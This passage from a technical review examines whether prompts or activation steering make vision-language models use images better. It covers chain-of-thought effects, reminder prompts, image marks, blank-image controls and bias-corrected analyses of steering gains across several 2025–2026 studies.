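The total loss is about 12.5 points, close to the 13.1 that Zhang measured over the whole set, which includes some replies without a clear relation. Qwen3-VL-32B, by contrast, followed its sentences almost perfectly, but they were less accurate than its direct answers.

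The formula is of little use for prediction, because $W$ can be measured only after the model has written its reasoning, but it does explain why the studies disagree. Chain-of-thought should help a model that describes a scene more accurately than it answers questions about it, and hurt a model that answers more accurately than it describes. MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, two open models trained to reason, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points on the same drawings because their written relations were more accurate than their direct answers.

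On 767 ordinary benchmark questions that Zhang had set aside, accuracy did not change significantly for any of the seven smaller models, with changes ranging from −3.1 to +1.3 points. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on questions about which marked point is closer and rose by almost 9 on questions about which object is higher. Displacement therefore does occur with ordinary photographs, but its average effect on accuracy can be close to zero, even though its effect on a particular question may be larger.

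### The habit can be trained away

Two prompts that asked the model to attend to the picture first scored 4.2 and 4.5 points below direct answers on the drawings, and both also lowered accuracy on natural photographs. Filling in a structured form with the objects' positions worked better than free prose for some models, but the completed forms mostly recorded the same "lower is closer" shortcut.

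Training worked much better. Zhang finetuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 5,040 examples that paired a computer-drawn scene with the model's own reasoning, and rewarded only the answer that fit the scene. The reasoning was wrong in 13.3% of the examples, so copying it didn't always earn the reward. With the untrained model's text held fixed, the effect of mirroring a photograph rose from 1.3 points to 90.7. The loss from chain-of-thought on the main pool shrank from 3.0 points to 0.1, and direct answers on natural images became about 3 points more accurate. This was a single pilot on one model, but it suggests that the habit comes from training rather than from how VLMs take in images.

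### Closed models were not hurt overall

Five of the six closed models got at least 99% of Zhang's standard pairs of drawings right without a chain-of-thought prompt. Zhang therefore made a harder set, with thin overlaps, low contrast, blur and extra shapes. The first two columns of numbers below give accuracy on this harder set in percent, and the last two give the image effect in points on a sample of 150 prompts.

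| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, chain-of-thought | Image effect, direct | Image effect, own text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 91.3 | 93.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 96.7 | 96.9 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 77.4 | 78.8 | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 69.2 | 70.9 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 61.0 | 59.4 | 14.0 | 2.7 |

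Chain-of-thought didn't significantly reduce any model's ability to tell which shape was in front, and it slightly improved GPT-6-Astra's. The "direct" answers often involved hidden reasoning, so the comparison was partly between two kinds of reasoning. But chain-of-thought didn't significantly reduce this ability even in the four models where Zhang could turn the hidden reasoning down or off.

In the swap test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon answered according to the new picture rather than their own text almost as often as if they had written nothing. The other three models followed their text, as the open models did.

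The first three models may have better vision, but reasoning before they answered may also have helped them. Zhang ran the three models that stuck to their text with reasoning turned off. Claude reasoned before every answer to a swapped picture, and GPT-6-Astra did so before 145 of 150, but there is no report of whether Gemini reasoned. In the five hard cases where GPT-6-Astra didn't reason, it gave the same answer for both pictures. But on an easier set, it followed the picture in all 59 cases where it didn't reason, so thinking again before the answer isn't always necessary.

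A model that follows a swapped picture isn't necessarily checking its work. In 17 of the 150 cases, Claude had written a false relation about the original drawing, and the swap made that relation true. Claude then often rejected the relation for the new drawing but tended to accept it for the original, where it was false. Zhang concludes that Claude was noticing the change in the picture rather than correcting its mistake.

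### What this means for a claim about small models

Gan and colleagues' models had 3 to 10 billion parameters. Size alone doesn't remove the dependence on written text among open models, since Qwen3-VL-32B shows this dependence as clearly as the smaller ones. But the failure of chain-of-thought in a 7-billion-parameter model is poor evidence about GPT-6-Astra, which performed no worse when it wrote out its reasoning and could still use the image afterwards. Any claim that prompting fails in VLMs because text takes the place of the image would have to exclude at least three of the strongest models of 2026.

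The original claim about short reminders is harder to update because none of these studies gave such reminders to a frontier model. Outside researchers can't repeat the full comparison on closed models because they can't access the hidden states, but they could still run the prompting half. Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 15% of the harder drawings wrong and HY4 about 30%, which is enough errors to test whether "pay attention to which shape overlaps the other" helps a model that follows instructions well.

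## Which prompts do raise visual accuracy

Gan and colleagues' thirty reminders told the models to do what the questions already required. Some written instructions that supply a fact or a method, or trigger something the model learned in training, have raised accuracy by much more than 1 point. But several of the largest gains credited to prompting come from editing the picture, which is a different intervention.

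### Reminders add a few points

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe or a fifth leg to a puma, and asked five VLMs to count the stripes or legs. All five models were right about every unaltered picture in a preliminary check. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.1%, and about three quarters of the time they gave the answer that was correct for the unaltered version.

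The researchers tried two reminders. In the first, they told the model to set aside prior knowledge and "answer only based on what is visible in the image". In the second, given after the model's first answer, they asked it to double-check. The table gives accuracy in percent and changes in percentage points.

| Model | No reminder | "Only what is visible" | Double-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | +3.7 | +4.2 |
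| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.6 | +2.7 | +4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| o3 | 18.5 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| o4-mini | 20.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| **Average** | **17.1** | **+1.9** | **+2.7** |

When Vo and colleagues ran two of the models five times without reminders, accuracy typically varied by about half a percentage point, so the smallest gains here may be noise. The larger gains are probably real, but every model's accuracy is still close to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini also reason before they answer, which Gan and colleagues' models could not do, so the inability to reason first can't fully explain why reminders help so little.

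A badly chosen word can lower accuracy more than a reminder raises it. In Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, naming the object in the question, such as "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle", lowered accuracy by an average of 4.8 points, while the "only what is visible" reminder raised it by about 2.4 points.

Newer models do better on such pictures, but reminders still help only a little. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. With reasoning turned off, the models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. When the researchers warned the models that some pictures were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, while people scored about 97% with or without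 the warning.

The instruction barely changed the results on ordinary pictures, so the models weren't just switching to unusual numbers. Unlike a plain reminder, it also states that the usual count may be wrong, but it still closed only about a tenth of the gap between the models and people. Letting four of the models reason first helped about as much, adding 3.8 points.

### A hint can change the answer without improving the count

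A more specific hint, combined with labeled examples, raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals from 9.5% to 60.8%. Vo and colleagues showed the model a four-legged and a five-legged animal, each labeled with its number of legs, and then asked about a new picture with the hint that this animal had an unusual number of legs. Similar examples without the hint raised accuracy to about 25%.

This gain may have little to do with seeing the legs. Of the 91 animals in the test, 68 are mammals with five legs and the rest are birds with three. A model that answered "five" every time would score 75% without looking at any picture, and the examples had just shown it an animal with five legs. Giving the same hint with blank images, or with pictures of ordinary animals, would show how much of the gain depends on the picture.

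The result for o4-mini strengthens that doubt, because the prompt changed most of the model's answers but barely improved its accuracy. With the same examples and hint, the share of answers that matched the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy reached only 8.3%. Nearly four fifths of the answers were other wrong numbers.

### Methods work when the model can carry them out

A prompt can also tell the model how to work out the answer. The best-known success is *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning* (Liao, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), in which VLMs estimated sizes and distances in photographs, such as the height of a stack of towels on a counter. Liao and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o sometimes used a nearby object as a ruler. For example, a kitchen counter is usually about 36 inches high, and the towels looked about a third as high, so the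 stack should be about 12 inches.

An estimate $\hat d$ of a true length $d^*$ counted as correct if it was within a factor of two:

$$\max\left(\frac{\hat d}{d^*},\; \frac{d^*}{\hat d}\right) \le 2$$

GPT-4o was correct in 83% of the replies that used a reference object and 64% of the others. Liao and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt, SpatialPrompt, that told models to first find good reference objects. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the two halves of their test.

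| Model | Question only | "Think step by step" | SpatialPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.8 | 3.6 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.4 | 22.3 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4V | 23.5 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.2 | 65.0 | 67.3 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gained 48 points mostly because it stopped refusing to answer. Without the prompt, it consistently refused to give measurements, and refusals counted as wrong answers. GPT-4V gained nearly as much from a plain "step by step" prompt as from SpatialPrompt, so the reference objects may have added only about 3 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash is the best evidence for the method itself, since only SpatialPrompt raised its score.

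The method does fit Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps mainly help with calculations, because estimating the towels involves calculating with a known length and a ratio.

Later work has been less encouraging. *Metric-Bench* (2026) points out that SpatialPrompt doesn't give the model the true size of any reference object, so the scale of the scene remains uncertain. When Metric-Bench's own questions supplied some measurements, open models could estimate well if the measured object was close to the target, but did badly if it was far from it, because they compared pixel sizes without properly allowing for perspective. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that telling small and medium Qwen2-VL models to think first, or to observe first, did not help with spatial questions about videos.

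Counting shows most clearly that a sensible method can fail when a model hasn't been trained to carry it out. Vo and colleagues told their five models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then give the total. Average accuracy on the animals rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%. Moondream-2B, a far smaller VLM trained to locate objects, has a counting function that returns a list of points, and it scored 74.4% on the same animals.

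The right wording can matter a lot for a model trained to point to objects. The two Molmo models in the study have this training, but they don't always point. They pointed 39% of the time when asked questions like "How many legs does this animal have?" and 63% of the time when told "Count the legs of this animal." With this change in wording, their average accuracy across all the tasks rose from 29.5% to 45.3%, while that of the five commercial models rose by 1.2 points.

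That short prompt raised accuracy by 16 points without adding any information about the picture. Vo and colleagues attribute the gain to pointing, but that may not be the whole explanation, because when the Molmo models pointed, their accuracy was only 3.4 and 9.5 points above their overall averages. Even so, the result shows that wording can improve a VLM's visual accuracy. It also suggests a better test for PaliGemma 2, which Steiner and colleagues trained to locate objects. Gan and colleagues could have used a prompt in the format of that training instead of a sentence about emphasizing positions.

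### Marks on the picture

Set-of-Mark prompting puts the extra information into the image. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, in which a separate vision model divides the image into regions. Software then draws a number on each region, as far as possible from the region's edges, so that it's clear which region the number labels. If the VLM is asked to find the laptop behind the beer bottle, it can answer with the number on that region, such as "6".

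On a small test of finding the object that a phrase describes, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 86.4% when objects in the image had numbered marks. But without marks, GPT-4V had to write the coordinates of a box around the object, which it did very badly. With marks, it only had to pick a number, because another model had already outlined the objects. LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, two open VLMs of the time, could hardly interpret the marks.

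In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) compared marks with a written prompt and with steering. Their 994 questions show a screenshot and ask the model where to click, for example on the item to the left of "Save". Each question has a twin with the opposite relation, such as "right of", which makes the other of two candidate items correct. None of the 19 models they tested got more than about 32% right.

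They tried all three interventions on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 22% without help:

| Intervention | Change in accuracy | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that spells out the relation and breaks the task into steps | +0.5 | 0.51 |
| Steering | +1.5 | 0.066 |
| Numbered marks on the two candidates | +35.1 | below $10^{-50}$ |

Jahin and Parvez made their steering vector by averaging the difference between the model's hidden states on questions it got right and questions it got wrong, and added it at layers 12 to 19. Judging by the $p$-value, the true gain is unlikely to be much more than 3 points, well below the average gain of 7.6 points that Gan and colleagues got from mean shift. A vector made the same way for longer replies did change reply length, so the method could control the output.

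This null result covers only one model, one task and one way of making a steering vector, and the vector did not come from text. But the written prompt and steering were tested on the same model and questions, and neither clearly helped. So when a prompt fails to help a VLM, steering may not do better.

The gain from marks looks less impressive after accounting for guessing. Jahin and Parvez used the answer key to mark only the correct item and its rival, so a model that picked a mark at random would score 50%.

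| Model | Accuracy without marks | Accuracy with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 | 57 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 10 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 40 |

Qwen's 57% is only 7 points above chance, and OS-Atlas is barely above it. Claude's 40% is below chance, presumably because Claude often chose neither mark. On questions about the order of items in a list, Qwen scored 81% without marks, and adding them cut its score by 32 points, to about chance. Of the four models, only GPT-5 had an ability to tell the two items apart that marks clearly revealed.

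The marks mostly removed the need to find the two candidate items. Without marks, 60% to 92% of clicks landed on neither item, depending on the model or type of question. For relations such as left and right, clicks that landed on one of the two usually landed on the correct one. Jahin and Parvez conclude that marking "bypasses the spatial skill it should test", and they treat the marked scores as an upper limit because a real user wouldn't know which two items to mark. That seems right, and for three of the four models the marked scores may be too high even as an upper limit if much of the gain comes from guessing.

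### Cropping and zooming are a different intervention

Many recent models can crop or enlarge part of an image before they answer. This goes beyond direct prompting as Gan and colleagues tested it, because the vision encoder processes the enlarged region and produces new visual tokens, while a reminder leaves the image unchanged. Any improvement from cropping therefore doesn't show that words alone would have helped.

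Other edits to the picture are in the same category as cropping. When Vo and colleagues removed or replaced the backgrounds of their altered pictures, average accuracy rose by 21.1 points, far more than with either reminder. When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, the same as with their written warning.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ready-made crops, enlargements, boxes and outlines while keeping the question fixed. Crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but their overall effects on several open models were weak or harmful. So showing the relevant detail more clearly is not always enough, which fits the earlier evidence that VLMs can hold visual information without using it.

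Models with these tools also have to decide when to use them. Vo and colleagues found that o4-mini used its tools on only about 30% of questions, and its accuracy was 1.9 points higher with access to them than without. They also report a 4.8-point gain, but it compares different image sizes. The model scored 51.6% on the questions where it used a tool, but it chose those questions itself, so using tools on every question might not bring the same improvement. It used tools on 40% of the animal questions and got only 8.3% of those right.

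A written instruction such as "Zoom in on the legs first" could raise accuracy by making the model call a tool that returns a new image. Researchers would need to run the same instruction with the tools switched off to find out whether the words or the new image produced the gain.

### How far "prompting barely helps" holds

The evidence supports the narrow claim that telling a VLM to look carefully, focus on positions or trust the picture usually raises accuracy by no more than about 5 points. This holds for Gan and colleagues' small models, the commercial models of 2025 and, on average, the 16 models in *CounterCount*, some of them from 2026.

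Some prompts do raise visual accuracy. Molmo improved by 16 points when the question said "count", and Gemini 1.5 Flash improved by 22 when the prompt supplied a way to measure. These prompts seem to work by getting the model to use a skill it already has, and they don't help models that lack the skill or already use it without the prompt. Asking a model to write more is not enough, since prompts to describe where an object is and chain-of-thought prompts have not reliably raised accuracy on simple spatial questions.

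Gan and colleagues' result is therefore a fair comparison of steering with reminders, but not with the best available prompt. For counting, a fairer test would use a model trained to point and compare a prompt that triggers pointing with a steering vector.

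## Whether steering makes the model see better

Gan and colleagues' post, *text steers vision*, describes a steered model as "better at visual understanding". That could explain a rise in accuracy, but so could a change in which answer the model gives when it is unsure, which could happen even if the model didn't use the picture. Steering can't restore details the encoder has lost, so "seeing better" can only mean making better use of the details that remain.

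The simplest test is a blank-image control. Researchers repeat the experiment with a plain grey picture and check whether the gain disappears.

### A 20-point gain that did not need the picture

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (June 2026), Liao and colleagues ran this control on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 1,047 questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective. They sorted the questions by direction (left/right, above/below or front/back) and offered only the two opposite answers to each, in random order, so guessing would score 50%.

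The above/below questions looked like a clear case of unused knowledge. A linear probe could read the right answer from the hidden states 94.1% of the time, yet the model answered only 58.5% correctly. Liao and colleagues picked 64 neurons in the middle-to-late layers that best separated "above" from "below", and added this vector to the model's computation there:

$$\gamma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{64} \mathrm{sign}(d_i)\,a_i(x)\right)\hat d$$

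Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on question $x$, the sign depends on which of the two answers the neuron favors, $\hat d$ is the above/below direction, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 2$, accuracy rose to 79%. Left/right accuracy barely changed, and the same edit in layers 2 to 6 had no effect.

Then they replaced every picture with a grey one. The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points. Each kind of question has its own steering direction.

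| Questions | Accuracy with picture | Accuracy with grey image | Steering gain with picture | Steering gain with grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 82.4 | 49.4 | +3 | about 0 |
| Above/below | 58.5 | 59.6 | +21 | +19 |
| Front/back | 31.4 | 45.1 | 0 or less | about 0 |

On above/below questions, the model did equally well without the picture. Steering improved its score by 20.5 points with the picture and 19.1 points without it, so at most about 1.4 points of the improvement depended on the picture.

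The paper says in one place that the researchers chose $\gamma$ on separate validation questions, and in another that they tried its values on the test questions. The 20 points may therefore be slightly too high, but the comparison between pictures and grey images should be unaffected because both used the same $\gamma$.

### How a lean towards "above" produces these numbers

The above/below set has 376 questions, and the right answer is "above" for only 31% of them, or about 117. Liao and colleagues estimate that the unsteered model got 99% of these right but only 40% of the 259 "below" questions. That makes about 116 plus 104 correct answers:

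$$\frac{116 + 104}{376} \approx 58.5\%$$

The model answered "above" about 271 times, more than twice as often as it should have. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on the two kinds of question, is about 70%. This is higher than its overall accuracy of 58.5% because balanced accuracy gives the rarer "above" questions equal weight.

We can calculate the effect of steering by applying the same arithmetic to their other raw and balanced scores. Because of rounding, these percentages could be off by a couple of points.

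| | Right on "above" questions | Right on "below" questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, unsteered | 99 | 40 | 59 |
| Picture, steered | 96 | 71 | 79 |
| Grey image, unsteered | 98 | 42 | 60 |
| Grey image, steered | 92 | 73 | 79 |

The model already answered almost all the "above" questions correctly, so the gain had to come from "below" questions. Steering made the model answer "below" more often, and that answer was usually right.

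The steering weakened the model's lean towards "above". Liao and colleagues describe it as amplifying that default, which can't be quite right, because a stronger lean would have pushed accuracy down, towards 31%.

The steered model must have been getting clues from the question, because it scored 79% with nothing to look at, whereas always answering "below" would have scored only 69%. If the question is where a lamp is relative to a rug, for example, "above" is a good guess even without a photograph. The model seems to have combined guesses based on the objects' names with a strong bias towards "above", and steering removed much of that bias.

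A standard measure of how well answers separate two cases supports this:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of questions whose correct answer is "above" that the model answers "above", $F$ is the share of questions whose correct answer is "below" that it answers "above", and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A change in the model's bias toward one answer moves $H$ and $F$ in the same direction and leaves $d'$ roughly the same. $d'$ is around 2 in all four rows. The steered model's accuracy was 20 points higher, but it was barely better at telling the two cases apart.

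The probe's 94.1% is misleading for the same reason. A probe can detect a guess based on object names just as easily as information from the image.

### Left/right needs the picture, and front/back does worse with it

On left/right questions, accuracy fell from 82.4% to chance without the image, so the model's answers did depend on it. This result also shows that the control can detect when a model is using an image.

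A grey picture might confuse a model because it is unusual input, so Liao and colleagues also tried black images, random noise, scrambled patches and a real picture from a different question. Left/right accuracy fell to near chance with all of them. Balanced accuracy on above/below stayed within about 3 points of the original, except with scrambled patches, which lowered it from 69.8% to 60.5%. They count that drop as no real change, which is generous. But balanced accuracy was still 68.6% with the picture from a different question, which is hard to explain if the model was using the right picture.

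On front/back questions, the model did worse with the picture (31.4%) than without it (45.1%). Liao and colleagues conclude that it reads the depth correctly but gives the opposite answer. The same result could arise if the model and the benchmark define "front" differently. When they reworded the options as "closer" and "farther", accuracy was still only 32.7%, but this rules out a difference in definition only if the benchmark uses "front" to mean closer to the camera. On What'sUp's tabletop photographs, the same model got 99.5% of front/behind questions right.

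Because of this reversal, steering can produce large gains that depend on the picture without improving the model's vision. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 21.4% on the front/back questions, and rotating its hidden states by about half a turn raised that to 77.1%. Reversing each of its original answers would have raised it to 78.6%, so the model already had the information, and the rotation changed how that information affected its answers.

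Liao and colleagues then tested thirteen more VLMs, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and say that the same three patterns appear in every capable model. These are balanced accuracies with the real picture, in percent:

| Model | Left/right | Above/below | Front/back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6 | 69.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7 | 94.6 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
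| Pixtral-12B | 70.8 | 74.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8 | 78.4 | 45.6 |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47.4 | 57.4 | 47.8 |

Six of the fourteen scored below 40% on front/back, which is a clear reversal. The other eight scored between 42% and 53%, and with 153 questions, some of those scores are hard to distinguish from guessing.

The above/below column is also odd. Liao and colleagues report that these answers barely depend on the picture in any capable model. If that holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, it can answer correctly about 95% of the time from the wording alone, and the questions are a poor test of vision for any model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B doesn't ignore the vertical direction in general, since it scored 99.5% on What'sUp's on/under questions with the right picture and 47.6% with a wrong one. Liao and colleagues compared steering gains with and without the picture only on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so a gain like this can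 happen, but we don't know how often.

### What this means for Gan and colleagues' gains

Gan and colleagues report no blank-image control in the 2025 version of their paper. In the abstract of the 2026 version, they write that text vectors "enhance visual grounding" but don't mention such a control. It would have required only one more run of each test.

Some of their results suggest that the gains come from better use of the picture. With settings chosen on CV-Bench, mean shift still helped both PaliGemma 2 models on What'sUp-A and all three models on CLEVR. If steering only pushed the models toward a default answer that suited CV-Bench, there would be little reason to expect it to help on those datasets. What'sUp also includes photos of the same two objects in opposite arrangements, so the objects' names reveal little about the answer. When Liao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp-A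 without the right pictures, its accuracy fell to chance.

The color test supports the same conclusion. Steering towards blue moved the model's answer through teal for a green image and through purple for a red one, so the result depended on the image as well as the vector. But steering moved the answers away from the true color, so these results don't show better perception.

Even when a gain depends on the model seeing the picture, it might come from removing a bias toward one answer. Suppose a model says "left" for 98% of pictures where the cup is on the left, but also for 60% of those where it is on the right. If the two kinds are equally common, its accuracy is 69%. Removing the bias would raise accuracy to about 82%, even if the model got no better at telling the two kinds apart ($d'$ stayed at 1.8). That 13-point gain is as large as the one mean shift produced on What'sUp-A with PaliGemma2-3B.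 A blank-image control wouldn't expose the bias, because the model would score 50% on grey images both before and after steering. Researchers would need to report accuracy separately for each correct answer, which Gan and colleagues don't do.

The 34-point CLEVR gain in Idefics3 has the same ambiguity. A default answer can't produce 94% accuracy on counting, because always answering "three" is right only when there are three objects. The steered model must have been using the pictures, but we don't know why the unsteered model got 40% of the answers wrong.

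The model may have been miscounting, and the vector may have strengthened information about number that later layers had been underusing. That would be an improvement in how the model used the image. Or the model may have been counting correctly and then introducing a regular error into its answer, such as often reporting one too few. A vector that raised its answers would fix this, much as rotating the hidden states fixed Qwen3-VL-8B's front/back answers. The second possibility fits better with Super-CLEVR, where the same model gained only 2 points though it had plenty of errors left to correct. Gan and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the dataset is harder.

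Testing the model with a grey image wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict low scores without the picture. Examining the wrong answers would help more, as would checking whether a linear probe can already read the correct count from the unsteered model.

### Steering that amplifies what the model has seen

The best evidence that steering can help a model use an image better comes from a different method. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) tests three small VLMs on pairs of pictures in which two objects swap places. Each model gets the same question about both pictures, so the right answers are opposite.

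This design serves the same purpose as a blank-image control. A model that ignored the pictures would give the same answer to both and score exactly 50%, with or without steering, so scoring above 50% requires using the pictures.

Using activation patching between the two pictures of a pair, they found that a few attention heads mattered far more than the rest. They steered 1 head of 272 in Gemma3-4B, 7 of 832 in Ministral3-3B and 12 of 1,152 in InternVL3.5-4B, using this rule:

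$$h' = h + \alpha\,\langle h - \mu,\, v\rangle\, v$$

The vector $v$ points from the head's average output for one answer to its average for the opposite answer, $\mu$ is its average over all the training pictures, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ measures how far the head's current output is from $\mu$ along $v$. With $\alpha = 2.75$, an output 0.4 units from $\mu$ towards "left" moves to 1.5 units, while an output on the "right" side moves further right. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this method amplifies the difference already present in the head's output.

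Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL, which had started at 96.5%. The averages hide a lot of variation:

| Model and test | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral, colored dots, left/right | 67.3 | 88.6 |
| Ministral, What'sUp, front/behind | 67.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemma, colored dots, above/below | 78.5 | 97.3 |
| InternVL, What'sUp, above/below | 62.7 | 76.1 |
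| Gemma, What'sUp, front/behind | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Ministral, 3D objects, above/below | 100.0 | 97.7 |

Steering made no difference in the fifth row. Gemma's answers to those questions were no better than guesses, so the head had nothing useful to amplify.

Steering the same number of randomly chosen heads changed average accuracy by no more than 0.4 points in any model. On general questions about pictures, side effects were mostly small, but InternVL lost up to 3.3 points on one test, so Stöhr and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say the method does no harm there.

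They also tried adding a fixed vector to the same heads, which slightly lowered the average score in all three models. This suggests that a method that adapts to each picture has an advantage on questions like these, but it doesn't refute Gan and colleagues, who steered whole layers with vectors made from text.

Some of the gain could still come from overcoming a bias toward answers like "above", since a stronger signal from the picture is more likely to override it. It seems fair to call that better use of the image. But the method learns $v$ and $\mu$ from labeled pictures in the same datasets it is tested on, which is far more help than 20 sentences give. Stöhr and colleagues also compare it only with other ways of editing the model, so their results don't show whether a prompt would have done as well.

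### Steering that changes the words but not the solution

Geometry problems show the opposite outcome. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made a vector for auxiliary lines, which people add to a figure to help solve a problem. The vector is a mean shift computed from figures with and without these lines.

Adding this vector raised the models' scores for words like "parallel" and "perpendicular", but not for "connect" or "extend", the words a solver would use when drawing a line. None of the three models solved significantly more problems. The largest gain was 1.6 points, in Gemma3-27B, and the models proposed an auxiliary line in at most 15.3% of their solutions.

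Deng and colleagues conclude that the models perceive geometric relations but can't turn them into steps of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the vector is an average over many figures, so it can't specify which two points to connect in a particular figure. Whatever the reason, steering changed the models' behavior without making them more accurate. Jahin and Parvez's vector for screenshots also failed to produce a clear gain.

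Gan and colleagues derived their vectors from text alone, unlike Stöhr and colleagues or Li and colleagues. This makes the gains from Gan and colleagues' vectors more surprising and a control more important.

### What a fair comparison of prompting and steering would need

A study comparing steering with prompting should tune both equally, which Gan and colleagues did not do in their search. It could give each method, say, 100 candidates and use the same questions to choose among them. The prompts should include methods of working out the answer and wording from the model's own training, as well as reminders. The models should be instruction-tuned.

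The statistics should compare the two methods directly. Gan and colleagues tested each one against the unmodified model, but if steering beats that model significantly and prompting doesn't, the difference between steering and prompting may still be due to chance. In a paired test, if $q$ is the share of questions that only one method gets right and $\delta$ is the true difference in accuracy, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold requires roughly

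$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

questions. With $q = 0.2$ and a 5-point difference, that is about 625. CV-Bench's 150 test questions could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points.

Prompts need the blank-image control as much as steering does, because a hint can also change a model's guesses. For either method, the part of the gain that depends on the picture is

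$$G = (A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{none}})_{\text{picture}} - (A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{none}})_{\text{grey}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. For Liao and colleagues' above/below steering, $G$ is only 1.4 points. Pairs of pictures with opposite answers would make the test stricter, and separate scores for each answer would show whether a method had merely removed a lean.

None of this would show whether images are the reason that prompts fail. To test that, the same models would need to answer each question twice, once with a picture and once in words. Unlike the sentences in *Seeing or Knowing?*, the text version shouldn't state the answer. It could give each object's coordinates for the model to compare, or list the objects in a scene for it to count. The text versions would also have to be hard enough for the model to make mistakes, because Gan and colleagues note that models do far better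 when the same problems come as text.

If reminders raised accuracy on the text versions but not on the pictures, the images would be the likely reason prompting barely helps. If reminders raised accuracy on neither, the contrast with AxBench would come mainly from asking the model for correct answers rather than a change in behavior.
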